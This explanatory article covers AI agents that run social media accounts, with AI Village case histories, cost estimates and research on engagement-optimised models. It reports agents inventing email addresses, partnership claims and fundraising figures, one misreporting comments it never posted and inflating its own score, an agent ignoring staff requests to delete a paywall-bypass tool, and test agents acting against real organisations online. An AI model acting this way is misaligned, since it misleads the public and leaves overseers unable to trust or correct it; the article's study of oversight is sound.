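# AI Agents That Run Social Media Accounts and Campaigns on Their Own, and How to Oversee Them

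## AI agents, accounts and open-ended goals

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out actions as well as writing text. On its own, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only turns text into more text. It can draft a social media post, but a person has to publish it. If a programmer connects the model to one tool that publishes posts and another that fetches the replies, and keeps feeding the results back to it, the model can run the account. It can write and publish a post, read the replies, answer some of them and try something different the next day, without a person approving each step.

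Such an agent is obviously useful to marketers, hobbyists, charities, and governments that want to covertly sway opinion abroad.

### The terms

Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), conceded as much, and for its own purposes counted any AI system that has tools for taking actions. The programmer Willison (2025) noted down a shorter version from an Anthropic workshop: "models using tools in a loop". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 agent products, set a stricter test. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level objectives such as "make money", change things in the world instead of merely conversing, and cope with vague instructions. Even this bar is lower than it sounds. To meet the part about objectives, a product needed to make three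 tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions, and an agent that fetches a comment, looks up the commenter and posts a reply has already made three. (Words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand here, as they are for Staufer and colleagues: they describe what the software computes and imply nothing about a mind.)

AI Village is a convenient example because anyone can watch it. The non-profit Sage gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat room. In the spring of 2025 it started four of them on a single goal. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* gives that goal as "raise as much money for charity as you can". Sage is the *operator*, meaning the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it its goal and can stop it. The companies that trained the models are not operators in this sense, though they keep some control over what their models will do.

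The aim, "as much money as you can", is an *open-ended goal*, meaning one with no fixed list of steps and no point at which the work is done. An instruction like "Post this press release at nine" is not open-ended, because it names the step and the work is done once the release is posted. Since their goal didn't specify any steps, the agents had to choose their own. They searched the web for charities, one of them made a comparison spreadsheet, and they settled on Helen Keller International. They then opened a fundraising page, and the agent running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a Twitter account.

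*Per-action approval* is a rule that a person must accept each post, reply or other outward action before it happens. Truth Terminal, an AI account on X (formerly Twitter), works under such a rule. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, gave it a program that lets it read its feed and write responses, often dozens a day. But it cannot tweet without Ayrey's input, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), and Ayrey considers full autonomy easy to arrange but "irresponsible". Traders created a cryptocurrency token in response to the account's posts, which left Truth Terminal with holdings worth over a million dollars. Ayrey was less sure than the public that the AI was acting on its own. In an interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described picking through branches of the model's output by hand and wondered where the agent was in that process.

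Truth Terminal also runs on an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. Ayrey further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on conversations with another AI. Most commercial agents instead use models that stay on the provider's computers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied depend on such models, namely GPT, Claude or Gemini.

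Two more terms describe campaigns. An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shape opinion, usually while hiding who is behind it. The standard example is the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose staff posted on Twitter around the 2016 US election. *Coordinated inauthentic behavior* is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, described the policy's targets in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* as campaigns "that seek to manipulate public debate". Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, no longer requires that aim. It requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the people running it use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. A company that invents two hundred local mothers to praise its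 baby food, and takes care to make them look unconnected, could therefore fit the definition without any political aim, whether or not it uses software.

### Three generations of automation

Automated accounts are much older than AI agents. The familiar kind is the scheduled bot, which follows a script to post when a timer or data feed triggers it. X's developer rules freely permit these bots, with examples such as accounts that post news, weather, share prices or earthquake alerts. Covert campaigns used the same kind of automation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic campaigns as relying on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts.

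Language models brought a second kind of account, in which the model writes the text and a person still gives the orders. *Building a Write-Only Social Media Agent with Remote MCP* (Dougherty, 2026) describes an example. Dougherty has to post regularly for work, but opening a social media app to post often led to scrolling, and fifteen minutes could pass before Dougherty noticed. Dougherty therefore connected a model to Buffer, a service that queues posts for publication. The model helps draft and refine Dougherty's ideas, and the resulting posts go into the queue without Dougherty opening the feed. Dougherty calls this an agent, and it meets Anthropic's loose definition, but the model doesn't decide what the account is for or whom it should talk to.

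The agents in AI Village did decide such things. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeting, hosting a public question-and-answer session, sending out a press release and writing a post for a discussion forum. The agents divided the platforms among themselves, and one built on OpenAI's o1 took Reddit. Many Reddit communities restrict newcomers, so it began commenting to earn enough standing to post its appeal later. Reddit suspended it as a bot before it got that far. Although the plan failed, the agent had chosen an intermediate step to make a later one possible, which no scheduled bot does.

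| | Who decides what to say | Who decides when | Who decides to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled bot | A person, in advance, through a script or data feed | The script | The person who wrote the script |
| Model-written posts on command | A person, with the model drafting | A person, often through a queue | A person |
| Agent | The agent, within its goal | The agent | The agent |

A real account may fit more than one of these rows, since an operator may approve a week's plan but not review individual posts. It is also hard to tell from outside which row an account fits. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined top search results on TikTok and Instagram in three European countries. It reported that 121 of the 140 distinct TikTok videos with AI-generated imagery came from what the researchers call "Agentic AI Accounts". They classed an account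 as agentic if its ten latest posts consisted entirely of AI imagery, so a person who generated and posted images by hand would qualify. They acknowledge that the automation may be partial. The figure is good evidence that accounts devoted to AI material dominate AI material on TikTok, but it is unknown how many of those accounts choose their own actions.

### Automated, deceptive and unsupervised accounts

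People who complain about "bots" usually object to several things at once: that a machine is doing the posting, that the account misrepresents who runs it and, less often, that nobody is checking what it does. These issues are separate, and an account can have any combination of them.

In April 2026, AI Village repeated its charity fundraiser on its first anniversary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), one of the agents, posted on an online forum under its model name. The post identified its author as an AI agent, named AI Digest (Sage's website) as the project's operator, and asked for donations to Doctors Without Borders. The automated account deceived nobody, but no person was approving each post. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, the operators sent one message at the start, and the agents then worked "almost entirely autonomously".

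A troll account at the Internet Research Agency is the opposite in each respect. Schroeder and colleagues call the agency's 2016 operation "human-driven". Staff wrote the posts, so a person had seen every one, and the aim was to make readers mistake the author for someone else. Neither a rule against automation nor a rule that a person must approve every post would have prevented this.

Accounts combine automation, deception and supervision in different ways. Truth Terminal is automated, but its publicly known operator vets its tweets. Nobody vets an earthquake bot's posts, and nobody minds, because its script leaves it nothing to decide. The lack of approval starts to matter when the software has choices to make. On Christmas Day 2025 the AI Village agents were pursuing a new goal, "Do random acts of kindness". As Willison reconstructed it, they took this to mean sending unsolicited thank-you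 notes to strangers, including the programmer Rob Pike and the staff of an educational non-profit. The agents did not pose as people, but the messages were still unwelcome, and a person reading the first one before it went out might well have stopped the rest. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which accounts are automated, deceptive and barely supervised all at once.

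Platform rules mostly deal with the first two questions. X requires an automated account to carry an "Automated" label, to state in its profile that it is a bot and who operates it, and to link to an account that a human manages. The label shows readers that an account "is not human-run", according to X's *About automated account labels*, and the linked account shows them who is responsible. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior centers on false identity. X comes closest to addressing supervision by requiring developers to get its permission before launching AI-written replies, but it gives that permission once, for the whole system. X's listed requirements for automated accounts don't oblige an operator to read a post before it appears.

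Not saying that an account is run by AI is a grey area of deception. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose by default that they are AI, to users or third parties. An operator who wants an account to disclose this therefore has to arrange for it. Many would have good reason to do so. Schroeder and colleagues, who are otherwise alarmed about AI in politics, accept that openly labelled tools might help people who lack the time or language skills to take part in civic life.

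### Can an agent do this alone, and what oversight would it need?

The two AI Village fundraisers appear to offer a test of the first question. In 2025 the agents ran for 30 days, about two hours a day, with human visitors in the chat room, and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. In 2026, with much more capable models and a chat room closed to humans, they raised $510 from 17 donors. The gap was wider on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gathered hundreds of followers and its successor in the role, GPT-5.4, got barely ten.

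The drop in donations is not good evidence that the newer agents were less able. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, points out that most of the first year's donors were people watching the experiment, and that fewer people watched the second time, when agents were no longer a novelty. The 2026 agents also spent most of their promotional effort on other AIs, on sites built for agents, where they were unlikely to find donors. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz with little help, but did not attract an audience. Too much changed between the two years to say how much of the difference came from removing the humans, but the results suggest that keeping an account active and getting people interested are separate parts of the work, and that an agent may manage one without the other.

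Influence operations need to change people's minds as well as reach them, and human operators have found that hard. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter content in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think agents could escape the limits of cost and speed that held back human staff. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as unresolved.

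How closely people oversee an agent depends partly on how often it gets stuck. An agent that keeps getting stuck will have a person nearby even if no rule requires it. If it runs without getting stuck, its operator can walk away, and approving each action becomes a chore with no obvious benefit. Anthropic found a similar pattern among users of Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks for approval before each action by default. New users turn approvals off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed.

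That may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's assistant, whose mistakes the programmer can usually undo. Mistakes on social media are harder to undo. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled to be irreversible, and its example was sending an email to a customer. Publishing a post or replying to a stranger is much more like sending that email than writing a line of code, because somebody will probably have read it before the operator deletes it.

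## How an agent turns a goal into published posts

A language model runs only when a program sends it text, and it stops once it has replied. It keeps no record of earlier conversations. An agent that manages an account for months therefore depends on fairly ordinary software to call the model, include the goal in the text it sends, and carry out the actions specified in the model's replies.

### The loop, step by step

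Imagine a small museum that wants more people to take an interest in the history of its town. It opens a social media account, labels it as automated and hands it to an agent. One pass through the loop looks like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | A signal from a timer | A prompt that starts a session |
| Read persona file and memory | Stored text files | A prompt that now contains the agent's role, goal and notes |
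| Look at feed and past results | Replies, other people's posts, view counts | The same material as text or screenshots in the prompt |
| Plan | Everything gathered so far | A decision to post, reply or do nothing |
| Draft | The decision | The wording of the post |
| Publish | The wording | A live post, and a confirmation or error message |
| Record | The confirmation or error | A new note in the memory file |
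| Sleep | Nothing | Nothing, until the next signal |

The *persona file* is a stored description of the agent's identity, goals and expected behavior, which the agent rereads in every session. The museum's file might include instructions to be friendly, stay out of politics and attract visitors. Without it, the agent would start each session as a general-purpose chatbot with no information about the museum.

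The model acts on the platform only through other software. Binksmith describes one such setup in *How the AI Village works*. The prompt lists the available tools, and the model replies in a set format with an instruction to use one, such as typing some words or clicking at certain coordinates. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The model then picks another action, and the cycle repeats. The steps in the table therefore don't each match one reply. One reply may cover both planning and drafting, while publishing through a browser may take several, since the agent has to find the text box, click on it, type, and check that the post went out.

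Some platforms also offer a programming interface that lets software submit a post with a single instruction. A browser is more flexible because it opens any site a person can use, but clicking is error-prone. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in an online shop because it kept misclicking. Tekofsky expects such agents would do better with programming interfaces or text-only tasks.

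### How memory carries the goal

A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. After a few hours, screenshots and past actions would fill it. AI Village handles this by prompting each agent, after every 40 actions, to write a note of what to keep. The software adds the note to the agent's memory file, clears the rest and starts a new session with the updated file in the prompt. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

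The goal carries over from one session to the next because the operators put a reminder of it in their part of the prompt and the agent usually repeats it in its notes. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a profile of one Village agent, includes an excerpt from the agent's memory on November 5, 2026. The excerpt opens with the agent's name, its goal of maximizing followers on a platform called delve.town, its count of 63 followers, and an order from staff to stop posting on Twitter. This agent has gone through 5,754 computer sessions in 178 days, and at the start of each one the model could learn about earlier sessions only from the prompt.

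The operators' reminder stays as they wrote it, but the agent's notes change whenever it rewrites them. Binksmith says that an agent sometimes drops the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. Summaries also tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts about them, a subtler problem that the outside observer Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. While working on a goal to reduce global poverty, the agents built an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that future pitches should cite it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100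 million people. A new session knows the earlier work only from the notes, so it would have had no reason to doubt this claim.

### The heartbeat

AI Village runs its agents during fixed working hours. An agent that looks after an account all day needs a timer, and OpenClaw has one built in. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on the user's own device and connects a model to messaging apps. On Willison's machine, the tools it gave the model included file editing, running commands, web search and browser control (Willison, 2026). Those tools are enough to run a social media account, although OpenClaw is mainly meant as a personal assistant.

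Its periodic wake-up is called a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, the timer sends the model a fixed message every 30 minutes by default. The message tells the model to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if there is one, to follow it strictly, and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a set code word, and the software discards the answer without showing it to the user. The museum's file might tell the agent to check for new replies, answer questions about the exhibits, and write a post if nothing has gone out since the morning.

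OpenClaw skips a heartbeat if the file is empty or none of the tasks listed in it is due. If the file doesn't exist, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do. The default settings don't limit heartbeats to certain hours, so the agent can reply to strangers overnight while its operator is asleep.

HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary file, and the agent can rewrite it if the user asks. The documentation suggests giving the agent a standing instruction to replace the checklist when it becomes stale. An operator who follows this suggestion lets the agent write some of the instructions it will receive at its next wake-up.

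A designer must also decide whether each heartbeat continues the same conversation or starts a new one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another agent program, Hermes, which sends the recurring prompt into the existing conversation, so the model can still see the whole discussion. OpenClaw also does this by default, but it offers the option of a new session each time to cut costs dramatically. In a new session, the agent must rely entirely on its files, with the risks Kozobarich describes.

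### One day's work and what it costs

Suppose the museum's agent wakes every half hour, or 48 times a day, and publishes 5 posts and 30 replies in that time. Suppose also that it has work to do in 20 of those wake-ups and updates its memory in each of the 20. Each tool use takes one call to the model, and every wake-up ends with one more call, which returns a message that the work is finished.

| Activity | Times a day | Model calls each time | Total calls |
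|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up, fetch the feed and results, finish | 48 | 2 | 96 |
| Open a conversation and publish a reply | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Check earlier results, look up a fact, publish a post | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Update the memory file | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All activities | | | 191 |

Companies charge for models by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each call resends the persona file, memory, tool descriptions and recent feed, so a reasonable guess is 10,000 tokens of input per call, with perhaps 300 of output. The day's roughly 190 calls then use about 1.9 million tokens of input and 57,000 of output.

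The prices here are round assumptions because actual prices differ between models and change often. If a strong closed model, one that stays on its provider's computers, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the day costs about $11, or $330 over a 30-day month. If an open-weight model costs a tenth as much through a hosting company, the day costs about $1.10, or $33 over the month. An operator who runs the open-weight model privately pays for hardware and electricity instead.

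AI Village's actual spending provides a rough check on the $11 estimate. In June 2026, Binksmith put computing and infrastructure costs at around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents working 20 hours a week, or slightly under $8 per agent per hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro has averaged 169 computer actions an hour. If that is typical and each action takes one call, a call costs between 4 and 5 cents, and the museum's 191 calls would cost $8 or $9. This is close to the $11 estimate, but partly by luck, because the Village uses a mix of models and many screenshots.

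At the assumed prices, almost nine tenths of the bill is for input, the text the model reads. Of the 191 calls, 56 come from wake-ups in which the agent finds nothing to do. Waking it once an hour would save 48 calls, about a quarter of the total, if it still did the same work. The remaining equipment is cheap. The setup in freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* needs little more than access to a model and a machine that stays on, such as an old desktop.

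If someone at the museum spent one minute checking each of the 35 posts and replies, at $20 an hour, it would cost about $12 a day. That is slightly more than the closed model and about ten times as much as the open-weight one. An operator trying to save money will therefore consider cutting approvals before switching to a cheaper model.

### What the AI Village agents did in 2025

The museum's agent is hypothetical and makes no mistakes. AI Village shows how real agents perform. In its first fundraiser, four agents raised about $2,000 in 30 days, or 38 according to AI Digest's timeline. They had plenty of ideas for social media, such as making memes for one another's accounts, but Tekofsky found that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Twitter, kept a working campaign going. The others spent much of their time writing planning documents and progress trackers until the operators urged them to do something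 else.

Websites' defenses against bots caused some of the trouble. The Claude models refused to tick boxes falsely declaring "I am not a robot", so they could not use sites that required this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, like o1, lost an account. In June 2025, after the fundraiser, it accidentally tweeted its password while asking for technical help, and Twitter suspended the account.

The agents also made things up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email because this encourages people to give again. It wrote the message but invented an address to send it to. A human visitor had to explain why the email could not arrive.

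This habit continued after the fundraiser. Later in 2025, while promoting the benefits tool and a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained made-up claims about partnerships with charities or the game's popularity. Only dozens were delivered, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Tekofsky and colleagues then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. The agents made other false claims without first saying they would, so an operator who reads an agent's reasoning to catch lies will miss some of them.

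By the end of the year, the agents could build a small audience without people in the chat room helping them. Claude Opus 4.5 started a blog on the newsletter platform Substack and gained 98 subscribers in a week, though some were probably viewers of the project. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), an account of the same exercise, notes that the agents started their blogs but were less consistent about joining the wider conversation among bloggers.

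### What changed in 2026

The 2026 fundraiser raised $510, about a tenth of the $5,000 target on its donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*. The smaller audience was one reason. According to Kozobarich, the agents worried that people would not trust a fundraiser run by AI, and put more effort into making the donations verifiable than into finding donors. Their rules against contacting strangers also ruled out some obvious ways to find donors.

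Despite this concern with proof, one agent published a false claim about its fundraising. In a public campaign post, *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro announced that the fundraiser had reached $235 and beaten the previous year's $232. The previous year's total was actually $1,984. Wherever the $232 came from, anyone who checked the project's own website could have corrected it.

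The agents had become much better at working without help. In 2025 they needed visitors in the chat room to get them unstuck. By June 2026, staff typically sent one message to start a week's goal and one to four more to steer it. The project had also grown, and Kozobarich describes 27 agents working eight hours a day.

But after a year of watching agents run freely, the operators brought back per-action approval for the actions most likely to bother people. An agent must now submit the recipient and content of a message for approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for humans. Staff approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. The operators added this rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to other AIs are exempt.

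From July to November 2026, each agent pursued its own goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was to gain Twitter followers, and such a target tends to shape what an agent posts. It attracted about 145 followers with posts on retro gaming before Twitter suspended the account. In October, staff switched its target to delve.town, where it had published 501 posts and gained 63 followers by November 5. These figures come from a profile written by another model, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. If they are roughly right, a capable model with months to pursue one measurable goal still built a smaller following than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in 2025, when a crowd was watching.

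### What still goes wrong in long runs

Some of the remaining failures occur between publishing and recording. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 was running a campaign on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and reported that it had posted seven comments to people who maintain projects there. According to another AI-written summary from AI Digest, none of the comments had appeared. The agent's command tool had broken without giving an error, and the agent had invented the results. It had also invented a score for its own performance, which fell from 98.2 to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 discovered the problem.

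Another agent caught that mistake by checking whether the comments existed. Such checks became common in the Village during 2026, and several agents also retracted their own errors, sometimes within minutes. But having more agents doesn't prevent mistakes if none of them checks. In 2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and every other agent believed it was real. They spent more than eight hours searching for it.

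A false belief can also last for weeks if it gets into memory. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been running for more than 1,400 hours and had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto". According to *AI Village's Saving Gemini*, the document logged supposed proof of an intelligent adversary in its computer. Staff asked all the other agents to help, and they persuaded it to run some basic network tests. The tests worked normally, and it withdrew the theory that afternoon. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) points out that the agent had never tried such a test before. Its notes recorded the adversary as fact, so it started each session by looking for a way around it.

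Agents with open-ended goals also have trouble stopping. During the 2026 fundraiser, Claude Opus joined a blogging site for agents that had 37 writers. Tekofsky counted 187,460 comments there, of which Opus had written 187,270. In the autumn, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent near-identical messages to a dozen game developers, and staff had approved every one. Each message may have looked harmless alone, since only someone who remembered the others could see the repetition. On November 3, staff told the agent that its Twitter messages had become repetitive and asked it to stop posting there and contacting people. (The summaries don't explain how it was still active on Twitter after the suspension.) It agreed, then spent the rest of the day publishing a thesis on the physics of computer hardware, hundreds of chapters at a time.

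That agent answered, but AI Digest records no reply from Kimi K3, which a staff member asked on the same day to delete a tool it had built for getting past websites' paywalls. The staff member asked again later, and two more reminders followed on November 6. An agent receives a request like this as text in a prompt that already contains a lot of other text, and nothing in the loop makes the model act on it. Staff could still have switched the agent off, which works whether or not it reads its messages.

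## What a target of audience growth does to an agent's choices

The museum in the earlier example wants more people to take an interest in its town's history. Interest is hard to count, so a museum that wants to know whether its agent is doing a good job will probably tell it to raise followers or views, which are easy to count.

If an agent runs a local history museum's account, a target of gaining followers works for a while. People who like local history are more likely to follow the account, so a better post about the old tannery both gains followers and serves the museum. But the agent could also attract followers by posting pictures of kittens, starting a feud with the museum in the next town, or falsely claiming that water from the town well once cured the plague. The target gives it no reason to avoid any of these, so the reason would have to come from its instructions or training.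 The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the measure.

The loop makes this worse because the prompt at each wake-up contains view counts and replies, but nothing about whether readers learned anything true. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the AI Village agent with a target of Twitter followers, ended up posting about retro gaming, and its target counted followers regardless of the subject.

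An agent can drift away from what its operator wants in three ways. First, it can write many drafts and publish the one likely to get the most attention. This doesn't change the model, so the operator can simply switch off the selection. Second, someone can retrain the model on the posts that did well, which changes the model itself. Third, the agent can try to win people over in ways nobody asked for, such as using fake admirers. This can happen on the first day, before any feedback has come in.

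### Picking the best of many drafts

At the closed-model price assumed earlier, writing 20 drafts of 300 tokens each costs 15 cents in total. An agent trying to get attention for a post therefore has little reason not to write 20 and publish the most promising one.

Suppose that 5% of the museum agent's drafts are misleading, through carelessness or exaggeration. Honest drafts have an average engagement score of 0 and misleading ones an average of 1, and within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This gives misleading drafts only a modest advantage, since a randomly chosen honest draft would still outscore a randomly chosen misleading one about 24% of the time.

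An agent that publishes its first draft misleads readers in 5% of its posts. If it instead writes 20 drafts and publishes the one with the highest score, it misleads them in about 20%.

As a rough check, suppose 20 drafts include one misleading draft and 19 honest ones, which is the average mix. The best of the 19 honest drafts scores about 1.84 on average. To beat that, the misleading draft must score more than 0.84 above its own average of 1. If its scores follow a bell curve, the chance of this is 20%.

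The exact probability for *n* drafts is:

P(n) = n × 0.05 × ∫ φ(x − 1) × [0.95 Φ(x) + 0.05 Φ(x − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The first term inside the integral is the likelihood that a misleading draft scores x. The bracket is the chance that any one other draft scores less than x, and raising it to the power shown gives the chance that all the other drafts do. The formula multiplies by 0.05, the chance that a given draft is misleading, and by *n* because any of the drafts could win. For 20 drafts, the chance that the winner is misleading is 20.2%.

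| Drafts written for each post | Published posts that mislead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 15.7% |
| 20 | 20.2% |
| 50 | 26.8% |
| 100 | 32.2% |

The row for two drafts can be checked by hand. Both drafts are misleading 0.25% of the time. Exactly one is misleading 9.5% of the time, and the misleading draft wins 76% of those contests, which adds 7.2 percentage points.

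The share of the model's drafts that are misleading stays at 5% throughout, so testing the model alone would show no change, even though the museum, at five posts a day, would publish about one misleading post daily. More than half of the increase in misleading posts comes from the first 20 drafts, which add 15 percentage points, while the next 80 add only 12.

The example assumes that misleading drafts are more engaging and that the agent can predict which drafts will do well. If either assumption were false, the share of misleading posts would stay at 5% however many drafts the agent wrote. But an agent that predicts badly can still raise the share slowly, by publishing for a month, noting in its memory file which posts did best, and writing more like them.

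### Training on what did well

If the museum tells its agent to stop writing extra drafts, the share of misleading posts falls back to 5%. Training is harder to undo, because it changes the model that writes the drafts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to please an audience and then measured how else the models had changed.

The experiment gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta, three jobs: selling a product from its Amazon description, campaigning for a candidate from a biography, and writing a social media post about a news article. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, each with its own life story. Every character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts on them and picked one.

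El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular message and trains the model to imitate the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. This works like selecting drafts, except that it builds the audience's preference into the model. Text feedback adds to this by also training the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, which can identify the phrase that persuaded a reader. El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 examples for each task and tested them on 1,024 others. They then used GPT-4o to compare each message with its source and flag problems.

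These are the results for social media:

| Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
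| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

The abstract reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen trained with text feedback, and both make the changes sound bigger than they are. The trained model won 57.5 of every 100 contests, where an even match would give 50. Disinformation rose from about one post in 60 to one in 21. That nearly threefold rise should concern an operator, but about 95% of the trained model's posts passed the check for disinformation.

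Training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful. It made Llama's posts more popular and cut its disinformation by more than a quarter. Before training, Llama's rate of disinformation was nearly five times Qwen's, so perhaps many of its made-up claims were clumsy and the audience disliked them.

Results for sales and elections were more consistent, with increases for both models under both methods. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models and methods: the first from Llama with text feedback, the second from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Disinformation rose 26.2% for Llama with text feedback, so the mismatch doesn't make the paper's case look stronger than it is.

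When El and Zou replaced the 20 life stories with demographic profiles listing traits such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more contests. But disinformation in the social media posts now fell in three of the four combinations of model and method, and rose only for Qwen with text feedback, by 77.4%. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose on average with both audiences. So the better-supported worry for the museum is that an agent would learn to boast and to set the town against its neighbors. Whether it would also learn to invent facts seems to depend on the model and the audience.

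The disinformation was often minor. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the model trained with text feedback put the number at 80. The measurements are also rough. People who checked 20 of GPT-4o's social media disinformation labels agreed with 18 of them, and an error rate of one in ten is high for comparing rates of 2% and 5%.

A simulated audience also leaves out most of what happens on a platform. The characters had to choose one of two posts, while real users can scroll past both, look up the death toll, complain in the replies, and remember later that the account got it wrong. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish fabrications, which would reduce the effect. But a real platform also has a ranking algorithm and users who share what makes them angry, and these could reward exaggeration more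 than the 20 characters did. The simulation can't show which of these matters more.

One check used people instead of simulated customers. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the result with simulated customers. This is decent evidence that the descriptions GPT-4o-mini picks also persuade people. But the check covered only sales, and it tested whether the descriptions were persuasive, not whether buyers would have noticed a false one.

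*An Example Project*, from the documentation for the agent framework SuperiorAgents, describes how to train a model on a real audience. The software gives the model its X account's follower count as of midnight and prompts it for strategies to increase the number. The model then writes code to carry out one of them. It has access to the account and, if the operator wishes, to a cryptocurrency wallet or PayPal account with money to spend. At the end of the day, the software checks the follower count again. If the count has gone up, the software adds the strategy and its code to a collection of successes. Once the collection is big enough, the software retrains the model on it.

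The page reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the method gains followers. The design is a very clear case of the problem because no step checks how the new followers came. An agent that spent the PayPal balance on bought followers would record a successful day, and so would one whose dull post happened to coincide with a celebrity's recommendation. One part of the training data pairs each successful strategy with a garbled copy of itself as the example to avoid, which would mostly teach the model not to write gibberish. Most of the pressure to pursue followers comes from another part, which ranks strategies by how many followers they brought in.

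### Means that nobody asked for

The SuperiorAgents documentation also presents a wide choice of means as an advantage. It describes the framework as exploiting instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as getting money, skills and access. It compares the agent to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and that philosophers usually present as a warning.

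The clearest real case of an agent adopting deceptive means comes from a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents had to obtain a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. It left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. In ten runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

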